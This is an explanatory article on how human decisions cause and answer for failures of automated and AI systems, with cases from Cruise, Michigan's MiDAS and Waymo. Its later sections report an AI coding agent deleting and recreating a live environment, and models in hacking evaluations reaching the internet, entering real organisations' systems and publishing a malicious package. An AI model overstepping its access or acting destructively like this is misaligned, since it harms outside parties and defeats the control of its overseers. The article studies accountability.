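# Human-out-of-the-loop and human-in-the-loop AI failures: where the human cause lies and who answers for it

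## The two arrangements and the idea of a human root

Human-out-of-the-loop and human-in-the-loop are two ways of dividing a decision between an AI system and a person. In a human-out-of-the-loop arrangement, the system decides and acts, and no person can approve or stop the individual action before it takes effect. In a human-in-the-loop arrangement, the system's output has no effect until a person acts on it or approves it. Many systems fall between the two, in an arrangement called human-on-the-loop, where the system acts by default while a person watches and can intervene. All of these arrangements can fail, and in every case people designed, bought, configured, staffed or operated the system. Which of their decisions mattered depends a good deal on the arrangement.

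In an invented example, an industrial plant runs a large compressor with a failing bearing. An AI system reads the vibration and temperature sensors and classifies the machine's condition. Some months earlier, the maintenance department had switched to a type of bearing that the developer never trained the AI on. The AI classifies the readings as normal. Nine hours later, the bearing breaks up and wrecks the compressor.

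In version A the AI can stop the machine without asking anyone, and nobody staffs the compressor house. In version B the AI has no connection to the stop circuit. It displays "normal" or "shut down" on a screen in the control room, and an operator either presses the stop button or leaves the machine running. The operator sees "normal" and leaves it running.

The two versions have the same technical fault, the same sensor readings and the same gap in the training data, but the people involved differ. Version A involves whoever chose the training data, the engineer who accepted the system for this compressor, the buyer who changed the bearing without telling anyone who maintained the model, and the manager who decided that nobody needed to be there. Version B involves most of the same people, plus the operator and whoever decided what else the operator could see. The operator had a real chance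 to catch the fault if the control room also had the raw vibration trace and it had been climbing for six hours, but only a small chance if the screen showed just one word.

### In, on and out of the loop

The loop terms have no settled meaning. *Preposition Salad* (Singh and Szajnfarber, 2025) traces part of the confusion to inconsistent use across academia, government and industry. Computer scientists apply "human-in-the-loop" both to an annotator who labels training examples and to a manager who could in theory override a hiring algorithm. *Human-in-the-loop or AI-in-the-loop?* (Natarajan, Mathur and colleagues, 2024) argues that the term is often backwards, because in several of these systems the human is in control and the AI helps, so "AI-in-the-loop" would fit better. Version B is close to the systems that paper describes.

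Engineers tend to choose between the arrangements based on how much time is available for a human decision. Hobbs and Li (2023), in *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control*, recommend human approval for discrete decisions with long gaps between them, such as planning a trajectory. They put the human on the loop when human decisions may be too slow and not every action needs approval. Taking the human out of the loop may suit a craft that cannot communicate regularly with an operator.

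Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, replace the spatial picture with a sharper test based on what happens if the person contributes nothing. If no decision can take effect without the person, the person is a gate and is in the loop. If the process produces a decision by default and the person can prevent, change or override it, the person is a switch and is on the loop. This line falls between levels 5 and 6 of an older scale of automation, published by Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens in 2000. At level 5 the computer carries out a suggestion if the human approves, and at level 6 it gives the human a limited time to veto. Though adjacent on the scale, the two levels can produce opposite results when the operator has left the room. If the compressor's screen reads "press to confirm shutdown", the machine keeps running, but if it reads "shutting down in 30 seconds, press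 to cancel", the machine stops.

A mandatory sign-off therefore counts as a gate, however routine it has become. Someone who approves every output without reading it is still in the loop on this test. Whether that person provides useful oversight is a separate question, and the law has its own standards for it. A person on the loop who watches and does nothing makes no causal difference to that output, although they might have vetoed a defective one. If they do intervene, their intervention is necessary to the outcome that follows.

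The label also depends on the decision. Baum and Laux give the example of a car that prompts the driver to confirm each lane change, which makes the driver a gate for that decision. The car reroutes around traffic unless the driver overrides it, so for routing the driver is a switch. Emergency braking happens too fast for anyone to correct in the moment, but a driver who can adjust its sensitivity beforehand still has some influence over it. The same driver has three different roles, so knowing that "there was a human in the loop" isn't enough to tell whether that human could have prevented a given crash.

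Version B has the same complication. The operator is a gate for shutdown, because the compressor cannot shut down on the AI's advice until the operator acts, but it can keep running without anyone doing anything. During the nine hours that mattered, the compressor would have run the same way with nobody in the control room, so the operator contributed to the accident by not acting.

Version A also involves people, but at an earlier stage. Baum and Laux distinguish three kinds of on-the-loop involvement by timing. A synchronous supervisor watches live and can intervene at once. An asynchronous one reviews logs or audits and corrects later behaviour. An anticipatory one sets constraints and limits before the system operates. The supervisor might be the provider or the deployer, two roles Baum and Laux take from the EU AI Act. The provider develops an AI system, or has it developed, and puts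 it on the market or into service. The deployer uses it under its own authority. Any design choice could count as setting limits in advance, so Baum and Laux add conditions. The choice must concern a live system in a particular setting, and someone must be able to inspect the results and revise the choice. A plant engineer who sets the compressor's vibration limit and reviews it every month would qualify, but a vendor who fixes the limit permanently at the factory would not, because that is ordinary design.

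So the same plant can be out of the loop on the night of the failure and under anticipatory human control in the months before it. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, think this will be the normal condition for AI agents, which are systems that plan and carry out many steps towards a goal. Their example is an agent that handles a research leader's correspondence, dozens of items an hour. Approving each message would defeat the agent's purpose, and a periodic look at overall patterns is too coarse to catch a breach of confidentiality. They propose that the person specify rules, values and conditions for escalation beforehand, then inspect what happened and revise them. The proposal is philosophical, and how well people can write such rules is an open question. The compressor example suggests one difficulty, since the engineer who sets a vibration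 limit has to know that the bearing has changed.

Baum and Laux add a second dimension, how the person arrives at a judgement. In what they call complementary intelligence, the person could in principle reach the same judgement independently, as a radiologist can by reading the mammogram that the AI has flagged. In hybrid intelligence, the person thinks through the system. A surgeon who sees tissue boundaries in an augmented-reality overlay could not form the same judgement without it. This dimension is a matter of degree and is independent of the gate and the switch. It matters in version B because an operator can check the AI only to the extent that they know something about the bearing that did not come from the AI.

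### How much the person contributes

A person at a gate can have very little influence on the result. Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, measure this influence using an idea from computability theory called an oracle machine, a program that can pause, put a question to an outside source (the oracle), and continue with the answer. Here the human is the oracle. If $T$ is the machine and $f$ is the function the human supplies, the combined system is $T^f$, and one can ask how much its output varies with $f$. They call a question a *real query* if different answers lead to different sets of possible outputs. The power to halt the machine with no output doesn't count.

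This gives three set-ups:

- **Trivial monitoring.** The machine asks no real queries. The human can stop it but cannot otherwise alter what it computes.
- **Endpoint action.** The machine asks exactly one real query and then halts, and the human's answer is the output. In computability theory this is a many-one reduction.
- **Involved interaction.** The machine asks more than one real query, possibly with no limit fixed in advance, and computes between them. This is a Turing reduction.

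If the machine never asks a human anything and humans have no way to intervene, Chiodo and colleagues call it out of the loop.

They illustrate the set-ups with a route planner. Under trivial monitoring, the driver enters an origin and a destination, and the planner presents one route, which the driver accepts or rejects. Under endpoint action, the planner offers several routes with labels such as "fastest" or "most fuel efficient", and the driver picks one. Under involved interaction, the driver types "I want to visit my sibling". The planner asks when the visit is, then when the driver needs to arrive, then what they need to bring, and each answer affects the next question. The planner might end up suggesting the train.

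The boundaries are less clear in practice than in the mathematics. A planner that asks the driver a fixed list of 20 yes-or-no questions seems to be involved interaction, but in principle the driver could make the same choice from one list at the end. That list would have 2<sup>20</sup> entries, a little over a million, which is too many for any driver to read. Chiodo and colleagues acknowledge that the formalism leaves out such human limits.

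Their scheme also conflicts with the gate-and-switch test. They class accepting or rejecting a single route as trivial monitoring, which they equate with a human on the loop who can only stop the process. If the car cannot set off until the driver accepts, Baum and Laux would call the driver a gate, and therefore in the loop. I think the two schemes measure different things.

The gate-and-switch test determines whether anything happens without the person, while the set-ups show how much of the decision's content the person supplies. A driver who must accept the only route offered is necessary for the journey but contributes almost nothing to the choice of route.

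More human involvement makes a failure harder to trace. When a person gives a single approval at the end, an investigator can easily identify what that person contributed. After thirty exchanges in which each answer altered the next question, it may be impossible to tell which answer led to the harm. The same exchanges make the system's workings easier to explain, and Chiodo and colleagues call this trade-off unavoidable. They derive it from the structure of the set-ups, not from accident records, so it is better read as a tendency.

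### Another meaning of "out of the loop"

Human-factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, use "out of the loop" differently, to describe what happens to a person's attention. Merat, Seppelt and colleagues (2018), in *The “Out-of-the-Loop” concept in automated driving*, found an older use, one of the earliest, in a 1972 patent for automated aircraft control, where a computer could direct the planes and leave the controller out. "Loop" probably came from the control loops of engineering.

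Merat and colleagues propose definitions based on physical control and monitoring. A driver in the loop controls the car and monitors the situation. A driver on the loop monitors without controlling. A driver who does not monitor is out of the loop, even if they are controlling the car. Merat and colleagues treat these as levels of engagement along a continuum.

A supervisor who is on the loop, with full power to intervene, can therefore still be out of the loop in attention if they have lost awareness of what the machine is doing. Even if the operator in version B had to approve every shutdown, they could be out of the loop in this human-factors sense after months of glancing at a screen that always read "normal". Anyone reading an accident report has to check which meaning its writers intended. From here on, "human-out-of-the-loop" refers to the person's position, and "loss of awareness"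 to their attention.

### Physical, human and latent roots

Root cause analysis is a family of methods for working backwards from a failure to its causes. Industrial investigators often sort these causes into three layers. Latino (2018), in *Root Cause Analysis (RCA) vs. Shallow Cause Analysis (SCA)*, illustrates the layers with the example of a pump. Production has stopped unexpectedly, and the possible causes are the motor, the seal and a critical bearing. The investigator asks "how can a bearing fail?" and considers erosion, corrosion, fatigue and overload. Each leaves different marks on the metal (corrosion leaves pits, for instance), so the investigator can test these hypotheses against the broken part. The hypothesis that fits the evidence leads to the physical root.

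The next level down is the human root, which is the decision, action or omission that allowed the physical cause to arise. Here the investigator switches from asking "how can?" to asking "why?", to learn why the decision seemed sensible to the person who made it. The answers are latent roots, which are organisational conditions such as procedures, training, staffing and targets. Latino calls an analysis shallow if it stops before reaching them.

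With an AI system there is usually a software cause beside the physical one. The invented compressor failure might come out like this:

| Layer | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Physical root | Fatigue in the bearing | Fatigue in the bearing |
| Software cause | The AI classed an unfamiliar bearing's readings as normal | The AI classed an unfamiliar bearing's readings as normal |
| Human roots | The buyer told nobody about the new bearing; the engineer never checked which types the training data covered; the manager left the compressor house unstaffed | The buyer's and engineer's omissions, as in version A; the operator left the machine running |
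| Latent roots | No procedure linked a change of parts to a check of the model; a savings target favoured unstaffed running | No procedure linked a change of parts to a check of the model; one operator covered forty machines, with no raw vibration trace |

The operator's omission in version B is the easiest entry to find, since it is closest to the accident and can be tied to a named person and a time. Wong and Pawlicki (2025), in *A review of accident models and incident analysis techniques*, report that analyses in healthcare have often stopped at human error of this kind. They say it is useful to go further because one latent condition, such as a flaw in a training programme, can produce many different front-line errors, so correcting it can prevent more than correcting any single error would.

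Critics object to the word "root". *The process and perspective of serious incident investigations*, a review of investigations in community mental health services, found root cause analysis dominant in over 80% of the literature. It also reports the criticism that the phrase presumes a single cause and a straight line from cause to incident. Wong and Pawlicki call the resulting habit of looking for one cause "root cause seduction". Defenders reply that the method never required a single cause. *Root causes and fields of action to address unplanned hospitalisation*, which applies root cause analysis to long-term care, assumes that several causes add up before a critical event.

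That reply deals with the idea of a single cause but not with the idea that causes run in a straight line. Causes can also feed back into one another. In an example from Wong and Pawlicki, a flawed management procedure contributes to an unsafe act on the front line, and the procedure stays flawed partly because front-line staff under-report such acts. Neither the procedure nor the act is the root. Wong and Pawlicki contrast chain-of-event models of accidents with systemic models, which cover how parts of an organisation interact and allow for accidents in which no component failed. The three layers remain useful for asking whether an investigation has gone far enough, provided that "human root" means one human contribution among several.

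### Cause, blame, accountability and liability

Finding a human root doesn't settle who is responsible, because "responsible" has at least four senses. Causal responsibility is how much a person's contribution changed the outcome. Blame is a judgement that the person acted wrongly. Accountability is the duty to explain an outcome and bear its consequences. Liability is accountability that the law enforces through damages, fines or criminal penalties.

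A person can cause harm without being morally accountable for it. *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024) points out that there may be no moral reason to hold someone accountable for injuring an attacker in self-defence. The paper also lists ways in which computing obscures the connection between causing harm and being accountable for it. When many people build a system, it is harder to tell who caused a failure. Calling an error a "bug" can hide the possibility that somebody acted wrongly, and blaming the computer draws attention away from people who could answer for the error. In both versions of the compressor failure, it is true that the AI missed the bearing, but that description leaves out the buyer, the engineer and the manager.

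A person can also be accountable without being at fault. Baum and colleagues argue that someone who sets an agent's limits in advance must answer for what it does even if they did nothing wrong, because they could have taken precautions earlier. On that view, the manager in version A has to explain the wrecked compressor even if leaving the building unstaffed was reasonable at the time.

The operator in version B has the opposite mismatch. According to *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018), role responsibility (the duties of the operator's job) can diverge from causal responsibility when a person has little ability to influence a highly automated system. An operator whose only information was the word "normal" had a duty to protect the compressor and almost no means of doing so. If the same operator had been given a vibration trace that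 had been climbing for six hours, their causal responsibility would have been much larger, though their duty would have been the same.

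## When AI replaces the operator

When a plant removes its operator, people still decide how the machine will behave, but they decide earlier. An operator who heard an odd noise could stop the compressor even if nobody had written a rule about noises. Without an operator, somebody has to anticipate the noise or limit the damage from faults nobody anticipated. In version A of the compressor example, the people who could have done either had finished their work months before the bearing broke.

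### The decisions that remain

People still make at least eight kinds of decision. The provider makes some and the deployer makes others. For several of them, each party can easily assume that the other has done the checking.

| Decision | Who usually makes it | What can go wrong | How the error surfaces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defining the task and its limits | The deployer's managers, with the provider's designers | They choose something easy to measure in place of what they want, or leave the limits unstated | The system completes its task and the result is still wrong |
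| Choosing the data | The provider's engineers | The data leave out a condition that occurs in use | Wrong outputs arrive with no warning, such as "normal" for an unfamiliar bearing |
| Testing | The provider's testers or an outside firm | The testers share the designers' assumptions | The first real case of the missing kind is also the first test |
| Approving release | Executives on both sides, sometimes with a regulator | They remove the operator before the system can cope alone | Minor incidents pile up before a serious one |
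| Granting permissions | The deployer's administrators | They give wider access than the task needs | A wrong step damages something outside the task |
| Monitoring | The deployer's operations staff | They count outputs without checking whether the outputs are right | Customers or victims notice first |
| Updating | Provider and deployer | They change the equipment but not the model, or fix only the reported fault | Old failures continue after the fix |
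| Planning the fallback | The provider's safety engineers | They choose one automatic response for situations that need different ones | The response makes a small failure worse |

These errors can stay hidden for a long time. Overly broad permissions do no harm until a person or program uses them, and a gap in the training data does no harm until the missing condition occurs. Later decisions can hide earlier errors. If the compressor's engineer tests the AI on readings held back from the training data, the AI will pass because the new type of bearing is missing from both sets. Other decisions limit the damage. A vibration switch that stopped the machine at a fixed level, whatever the AI's output, would probably have saved the compressor.

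### Why one error repeats

An operator's mistake usually affects one machine or case, but an upstream mistake affects every machine that runs the same software and every case that meets the same condition.

Suppose 50 caseworkers each handle 20 benefit claims of an unusual type, and each caseworker has an independent 10% chance of misunderstanding the rule for those claims. On average, five caseworkers misunderstand it and get 100 of the 1,000 claims wrong. If one program replaces them, and its designers also have a 10% chance of misunderstanding the rule, the average is still 100 wrong claims, but the program will get either none wrong (a 90% chance) or all 1,000 (a 10% chance). With $n$ caseworkers, $k$ claims each and an error probability of $p$, the mean number of wrong claims is $nkp$ in both arrangements. The standard deviation, which measures spread, is $k\sqrt{np(1-p)}$ for the caseworkers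 (about 42 claims) and $nk\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ for the program (300 claims).

The program's error is also harder to notice. If five caseworkers reject claims that the other 45 would accept, a colleague or a claimant's lawyer can compare the conflicting decisions. The program decides all such claims the same way, so there are no conflicting decisions to compare. The difference is smaller in practice, because caseworkers share manuals and training and so make some of the same errors.

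On the other hand, one correction can fix every unit at once, if it works. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reports that the school district in Austin, Texas, documented 23 cases of Waymo driverless taxis illegally passing school buses. Waymo recalled 3,000 vehicles in December 2025 and updated their software, but according to the district the violations continued.

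### Cruise in San Francisco

On the night of October 2, 2023, a driverless taxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and then dragged her along the road. The car was empty, and nobody was supervising it continuously from elsewhere. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) reconstructs the sequence from two reports that Cruise commissioned, one by the law firm Quinn Emanuel and one by the engineering consultancy Exponent. Times are in seconds from the moment the car hit her.

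| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| −7.9 | The pedestrian enters the crosswalk against the signal. While she crosses the Cruise car's lane, the car accelerates from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph, because its software predicts that she will be clear in time |
| −4.8 | The software's predicted paths for the pedestrian and a Nissan in the next lane are consistent with a collision, but the software does not consider that possibility |
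| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph |
| −2.0 | The Cruise software loses track of her, and afterwards detects her only intermittently |
| −0.78 | She enters the Cruise car's lane, about 21.5 feet ahead. Braking now would avoid any contact, but the car speeds up slightly |
| 0 | The car hits her at 18.6 mph. The software classifies the collision as a side impact |
| 1.78 | The car stops with her underneath |
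| 1.83 | The car starts to pull over and drags her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph |
| 8.8 | The car comes to rest, after its software has detected the wheels slipping |

The pull-over was a fallback meant to reach what engineers call a "minimal risk condition", a stable stop that reduces the risk of another crash. Leaving the traffic lane might be sensible after a light scrape along the side. Carrier Management (2024) reported that Exponent found three errors behind the decision to move: the software failed to detect where the woman was, misidentified which part of the car had hit her, and got the car's own location wrong. Remote assistance staff connected within about five seconds, but the car was already moving again.

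Exponent found no hardware or software failure, meaning that no component broke and no code departed from its design. Koopman argues that the design itself was insufficient. If he is right, the human causes of the dragging include the decisions to let a car move off a twentieth of a second after hitting something its software presumed might be a person, and to remove the safety driver, a step Koopman considers premature. A safety driver would have had a good chance of noticing the impact and keeping the car stopped. Cruise later filed a recall for what NHTSA, the federal vehicle safety regulator, summarised as a defect that could make the car pull over after a collision when it should stay still. The recall covered 950 vehicles, all designed with the same fallback.

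Koopman also suggests, as an inference, a latent cause. Cruise had faced heavy criticism for cars that stopped and blocked traffic, which would have given its engineers a reason to favour moving the cars out of the way.

Cruise staff put much more weight on the Nissan driver, who fled the scene. Quinn Emanuel wrote that the accident would not have happened without that driver, and some Cruise staff called the scenario an "insane hypothetical". Even if both points are true, they don't excuse the fallback. The Nissan driver's actions explain how the woman ended up in the car's path, but not why the car moved again after it had stopped. A driverless car will meet accidents that other people start, and its designers have to choose how it responds to a collision even if they can't foresee the details.

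Cruise's disclosures to regulators were a separate failure, with different people behind it. More than 100 people at Cruise, including the chief executive, knew about the dragging by the time the company was talking to regulators and the press. On October 3, staff showed city officials the full video and discussed the dragging with them. But with California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), they relied on a video played over a faulty internet connection and did not mention the dragging aloud. The reports that Cruise sent NHTSA after one day and after ten days both left out the dragging. Quinn Emanuel attributed the first omission to a paralegal with "little oversight", but Koopman points out that the deputy general counsel and the communications director had both approved a draft that didn't mention the dragging.

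The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on October 24. According to Cruise, one reason the DMV gave was that the company had failed to disclose the dragging. ITS International's *Cruise says it 'fell woefully short' in aftermath of October 2023 collision* reported Quinn Emanuel's conclusion that the evidence it had seen did not establish an intention to mislead. Smith (2024) noted, however, that the firm's clients included both Cruise and General Motors, and that its report did not cover General Motors' internal discussions. Koopman recommends assuming that both commissioned reports present Cruise as favourably as possible.

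The personal consequences fell largely on people involved in the disclosure. Koopman counts eleven departures among employees who took part in briefing regulators, including the chief executive, who resigned. Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024) reported that the company dismissed nine executives and laid off 24% of its staff. Most of those laid off presumably had nothing to do with either failure. Koopman thinks Cruise arguably had to stop operating more because of its poor communication than because of the collision. The list of people who lost their jobs is much better evidence about the briefings than about the fallback that injured the pedestrian.

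### Michigan's automated fraud findings

In 2013, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency began using a computer system called MiDAS to find fraud in unemployment claims. Bridge Michigan's *Michigan changed unemployment rules. Now 648,000 may have to repay benefits* (2021) put the system's cost at $52 million and said it was meant to save money by flagging fraud and removing human review. MiDAS looked for mismatches between claimants' and employers' information. According to a critic quoted by Michigan Public (2015), it then issued a fraud finding very quickly and without human intervention. A mismatch can also come from an employer's mistake or a claimant's honest confusion, so the task was already wrongly defined when it treated mismatches as fraud.

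The agency established over 26,000 cases of fraud in 2014, more than five times the yearly average. That increase was visible without checking individual case files. MiDAS still ran without human backup until August 7, 2015, according to Government Technology.

The agency later reviewed 22,427 findings that the computer had made alone and judged 93% of them wrong, according to a Guardian report reproduced by the AI Incident Database. It then began reviewing about 28,000 findings in which the computer had identified the case and staff had some involvement. By May 2017 it had reviewed 14,454 of these and reversed 6,872 (47.5%), according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017).

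The comparison can't establish that human involvement halved the error rate. Nobody assigned claims to the two groups at random, so staff may have received a different mix of cases. "Some level of staff involvement" could mean an interview with the claimant or a few seconds at a screen. The 47.5% is an interim figure that covers about half of the second group. A reversal also doesn't prove that the claimant was innocent, because the agency reversed many cases when an employer failed to supply a weekly breakdown of wages.

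In 72% of the reversals, or about 4,950 cases, the agency had averaged a claimant's wages over a whole quarter. For example, a claimant might earn $6,500 in the first five weeks of a 13-week quarter, lose the job, and claim benefits for the other eight. Averaging gives $500 for every week, so the claimant appears to have been working while claiming. The US Department of Labor later disallowed the practice. Staff involvement had not stopped these findings, perhaps because staff averaged wages the same way the computer did.

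In another 15% of the reversals, the agency reached the claimant and learned something new. A caseworker with time to make a phone call might have caught those errors at the start. If the wage-averaging cases had all been otherwise sound, the reversal rate in this group would have been about 13%. A fair estimate of what the staff contributed would need the same breakdown for the 93%, to distinguish findings caused by averaging from those caused by having nobody check.

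Other published figures need careful reading. Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) counted 53,633 fraud cases flagged by the automated system, so the 93% applies only to the cases reviewed. A document on the Maryland General Assembly's website gives 40,195 cases decided by algorithm alone, 85% of them wrongly. The University of Michigan's Ford School (2024) refers to about 40,000 people wrongly accused, but in 2017 the agency used that number for everyone in the cases under review, including people whose fraud findings it upheld.

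Claimants were the first to lose money. The penalty for fraud was four times the alleged overpayment, so someone accused of wrongly receiving $1,000 faced a $4,000 penalty plus repayment and interest. The state could also take money from wages and tax refunds. According to the Wisconsin Law Review, the state's penalties and interest fund grew from $3 million to more than $69 million about a year after MiDAS started, and the state laid off many staff in favour of automation. The false findings therefore brought in money, which gave managers little financial reason to look for them, although these figures don't show that anyone wanted false findings.

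The public later paid for these errors. By May 2017 the agency had refunded $722,093 in reversed cases that had some staff involvement. That figure excludes findings the computer made alone. Claimants sued and waited nearly nine years for a $20 million settlement, according to the Ford School. A press report in the AI Incident Database said that the head of the agency's parent body reassigned the agency's director and that a new law required humans to verify fraud findings. The wage-averaging cases suggest that verification will help only if the verifier can question the rule as well as its application.

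### Software agents and their permissions

A software agent can act on any system its permissions cover. Granting those permissions is an ordinary administrative task, and it determines how much damage a mistake by the agent can do.

In December 2025, part of Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, was interrupted for 13 hours. The Standard's *Amazons cloud unit hit was hit by least two outages* relayed a Financial Times report that engineers had let an AI coding agent called Kiro make changes, and that Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment". Amazon replied that the event affected only one service, a tool for tracking cloud costs, in one region. It blamed user error, specifically a misconfigured role (a set of permissions), and said the cause was "not AI". It also denied the newspaper's report of a second event affecting AWS.

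Amazon's explanation and the newspaper's can be reconciled. An overly broad role made the deletion possible, and the agent used that role to carry it out. In root cause analysis, the role is a human root and the agent's step is a software cause. Amazon is right that a person with the same role could have done the same damage, but the tool still matters because another tool or person might have chosen a smaller change.

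By default, Kiro asks for authorization before acting, and users configure what it may do, according to an AWS statement in PYMNTS's *AWS Denies Report That Service Outage Was Caused by AI Coding Tool*. The same agent can therefore run with or without a human in the loop, depending on a setting. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* reported that the AI tools had operator-level permissions and that no rule required peer review. Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for access to live systems. Its statement does not name who configured the role. Attributing the outage to "user error" still leaves responsibility within Amazon, which built Kiro and employed the users.

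Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* reports that Amazon set a target for 80% of its developers to use the tool weekly. That target may be an underlying cause of the outage, but no published evidence connects the two.

The 2026 disclosures by AI developers also involved access that nobody meant to grant. Before developers release new models, the security company Irregular tests how well the models can hack. In a typical exercise, the model has to break into a simulated company and find hidden text. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed that its models had reached the internet during such tests and gained access to three real organisations' systems.

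Irregular and Anthropic shared responsibility for the set-up. Irregular built the environments, and internet access was on when it should have been off. Irregular also picked a fictional company name that matched a real domain, a match its background check had missed. Anthropic told the model in the prompt that it had no internet access, and set no limits on where to search. Anthropic also ran the models without the safeguards it puts on released products, to measure their full ability. It attributed the open connection to a misunderstanding with Irregular, and said that both firms could have checked the connection beforehand or watched the logs more closely.

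Anthropic said it would approach the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone". Meta, which disclosed a similar incident on August 5, attributed it to a misconfiguration by Irregular, according to The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026). In a letter, the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) still asked Meta about its own containment and who authorised reduced safeguards during the test. A developer that hires someone else to run a test still decides whether to hand over a model with its safeguards removed.

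Irregular accepted that it had made errors. Its *Addressing Recent Incidents* attributed the choice of company name to "human oversight", meaning that people had overlooked something. Its chief executive, Dan Lahav, also blamed time pressure, according to Bloomberg's *Firm Tied to Some OpenAI, Anthropic AI Hacks Blames ‘Error’*. Irregular usually had 48 to 72 hours to complete an evaluation, and this time limit is a plausible latent cause of the errors.

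OpenAI and Google also disclosed incidents in Irregular's tests. In *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*, Constantin (2026) reported that Irregular had confirmed all four companies' disclosures concerned the same issue, and read the pattern as mainly a supplier management problem. One supplier's error had affected four customers, much as one fallback had affected 950 cars. However, Irregular traced the issue to a single test scenario, while Anthropic described three. The matching company name can explain only one of Anthropic's incidents, but all of them involved the open connection.

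The configuration, too, is only part of the explanation. In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a model failure. After finding a fourth incident and studying the first three more closely, it withdrew that emphasis and concluded that the models had also reasoned badly and acted recklessly. It still believed that proper isolation from the internet would have prevented all the incidents. It has given METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, access to investigate.

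### The standard for a replaced operator

After an accident, an investigator can ask a human driver what they saw and compare their conduct with that of a careful driver. When an AI was driving, someone has to choose what to compare its driving with, and the company behind the system often chooses first.

On January 23, 2026, a Waymo car with nobody aboard struck a 9-year-old girl outside her elementary school in Santa Monica, California. She had got out of a car in a queue and was crossing quickly between stopped vehicles, according to the preliminary account in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) by the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents. The Waymo was travelling at 17 mph in a 25 mph school zone, about 40 feet beyond the end of a 15 mph zone. The girl reported minor injuries. The agency had not determined a probable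 cause when it published the account in March.

Waymo said that its car braked to under 6 mph before contact, and that a fully attentive human driver would have been going about 14 mph at contact, according to its own peer-reviewed model. If both numbers are right, the car had less than a fifth of the kinetic energy at contact that it would have had with the modelled driver, because kinetic energy rises with the square of speed.

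Even if the claims are correct, they appear to compare only what happens after the child comes into view. A careful driver might have approached more slowly, because children were arriving at school and a crossing guard was on duty. Some rough arithmetic from Waymo's own figures indicates how much this could matter. Under constant braking $a$ over a distance $d$, the speed at contact $v_1$ follows from the initial speed $v_0$:

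$$v_1^2 = v_0^2 - 2ad$$

Slowing from 17 to 6 mph gives $2ad = 17^2 - 6^2 = 253$ mph². Since $15^2$ is 225, a car that braked equally hard from 15 mph over the same distance would have stopped before reaching her. This calculation, which ignores the child's movement, shows that approach speed could matter as much as fast braking, though it doesn't establish that Waymo should have driven at 15 mph. People at Waymo influenced the approach speed long before that morning, and NHTSA's investigation includes that choice because it covers the car's intended behaviour in school zones.

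The comparison can also shift within a single investigation. Koopman found that Exponent's account of the Cruise crash switched from describing a machine confident enough to accelerate towards a pedestrian to invoking a human driver who could not have reacted in time. A human comparison can also count against a company, as when Exponent accepted that an alert human driver would have realised there had been an impact and investigated before driving on.

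Waymo says its cars perform better than human drivers around school buses, and notes that the reported violations caused no collisions. That bears on whether to allow the cars on the road at all, but it is a weak answer to the Austin district, which knows of a specific repeated fault and wants it fixed. A good average shouldn't excuse a company whose engineers already know which situation their software handles badly, just as it doesn't excuse a driver who keeps passing stopped school buses.

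### Does anyone remain responsible?

In a 2004 article, the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that learning machines create a "responsibility gap". On his account, people can fairly be held responsible for a machine only if they can predict and control what it does. A machine that learns from experience may behave in ways that neither its maker nor its user could have predicted, so neither can fairly be held responsible. Society must then either give up such machines or accept that, under our usual ideas of responsibility, nobody is responsible for some of the harm they cause.

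The opposing view is that someone is always answerable, because people made the decisions that led to the failure. This is convincing in most of the cases above. The agency averaged wages over a quarter, a practice that people could have examined on paper. Whoever grants an agent permission to delete an environment can foresee that it might do so. Cruise's software is closer to the kind of system Matthias had in mind, because it relied on a learned prediction of the pedestrian's path, but people had chosen to make the car pull over automatically after a collision.

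Anthropic's incidents are the hardest cases for the reply. In one of them, a model called Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 outside systems. Anthropic later searched its training data for the origin of the model's biased reasoning and found no definitive root cause. Perhaps nobody can trace that behaviour to a single human decision. But people decided to give the model hacking tasks without its usual safeguards, and nobody confirmed that the test machines were offline. People can answer for missing precautions against a known kind of harm even if they didn't predict the particular act, just as a dog owner can answer for leaving the gate open without knowing whom the dog would bite.

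That defence doesn't justify the word "always". Suppose everyone took reasonable precautions and the model still caused a kind of harm that nobody had reason to expect. Somebody could still owe the victims an explanation and compensation, as Baum and colleagues argue for people who set an agent's limits in advance, but it would be much harder to say that anyone deserved blame. Matthias's gap therefore still exists, but only for blame, which makes it narrower than his argument suggests.

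The more common difficulty in these cases is that too many people are partly responsible, which philosophers call the problem of many hands. The open connection, the missing limits in the prompt and the lack of live monitoring may each have been necessary for some of the harm in the Irregular tests. If so, each person involved can truthfully say that their omission would have been harmless without the others, even though correcting any one of them would have prevented that harm. Causal responsibility doesn't divide into shares that add up to 100%, so a large share for one person need not reduce anyone else's.

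Like a responsibility gap, the problem of many hands can leave nobody answering for the harm, but organisations can do more about it by naming the person who must make each check before a system runs. Irregular now plans to document each test's set-up and assumptions with its customers. The document would be more useful if it also named the person who must confirm that the test machines are offline.

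## When AI stands between the machine and the human

In version B of the compressor example, a sensor turned the bearing's vibration into numbers, the AI turned the numbers into a category, and the screen showed the operator one word to act on, "normal". These steps removed most of the information, including the fact that the vibration had been climbing for six hours.

People shaped every step. Engineers placed the sensor and trained the AI. Somebody chose the score at which "normal" changes to "shut down", a designer decided to show the operator a single word, and a manager gave the operator forty machines to watch.

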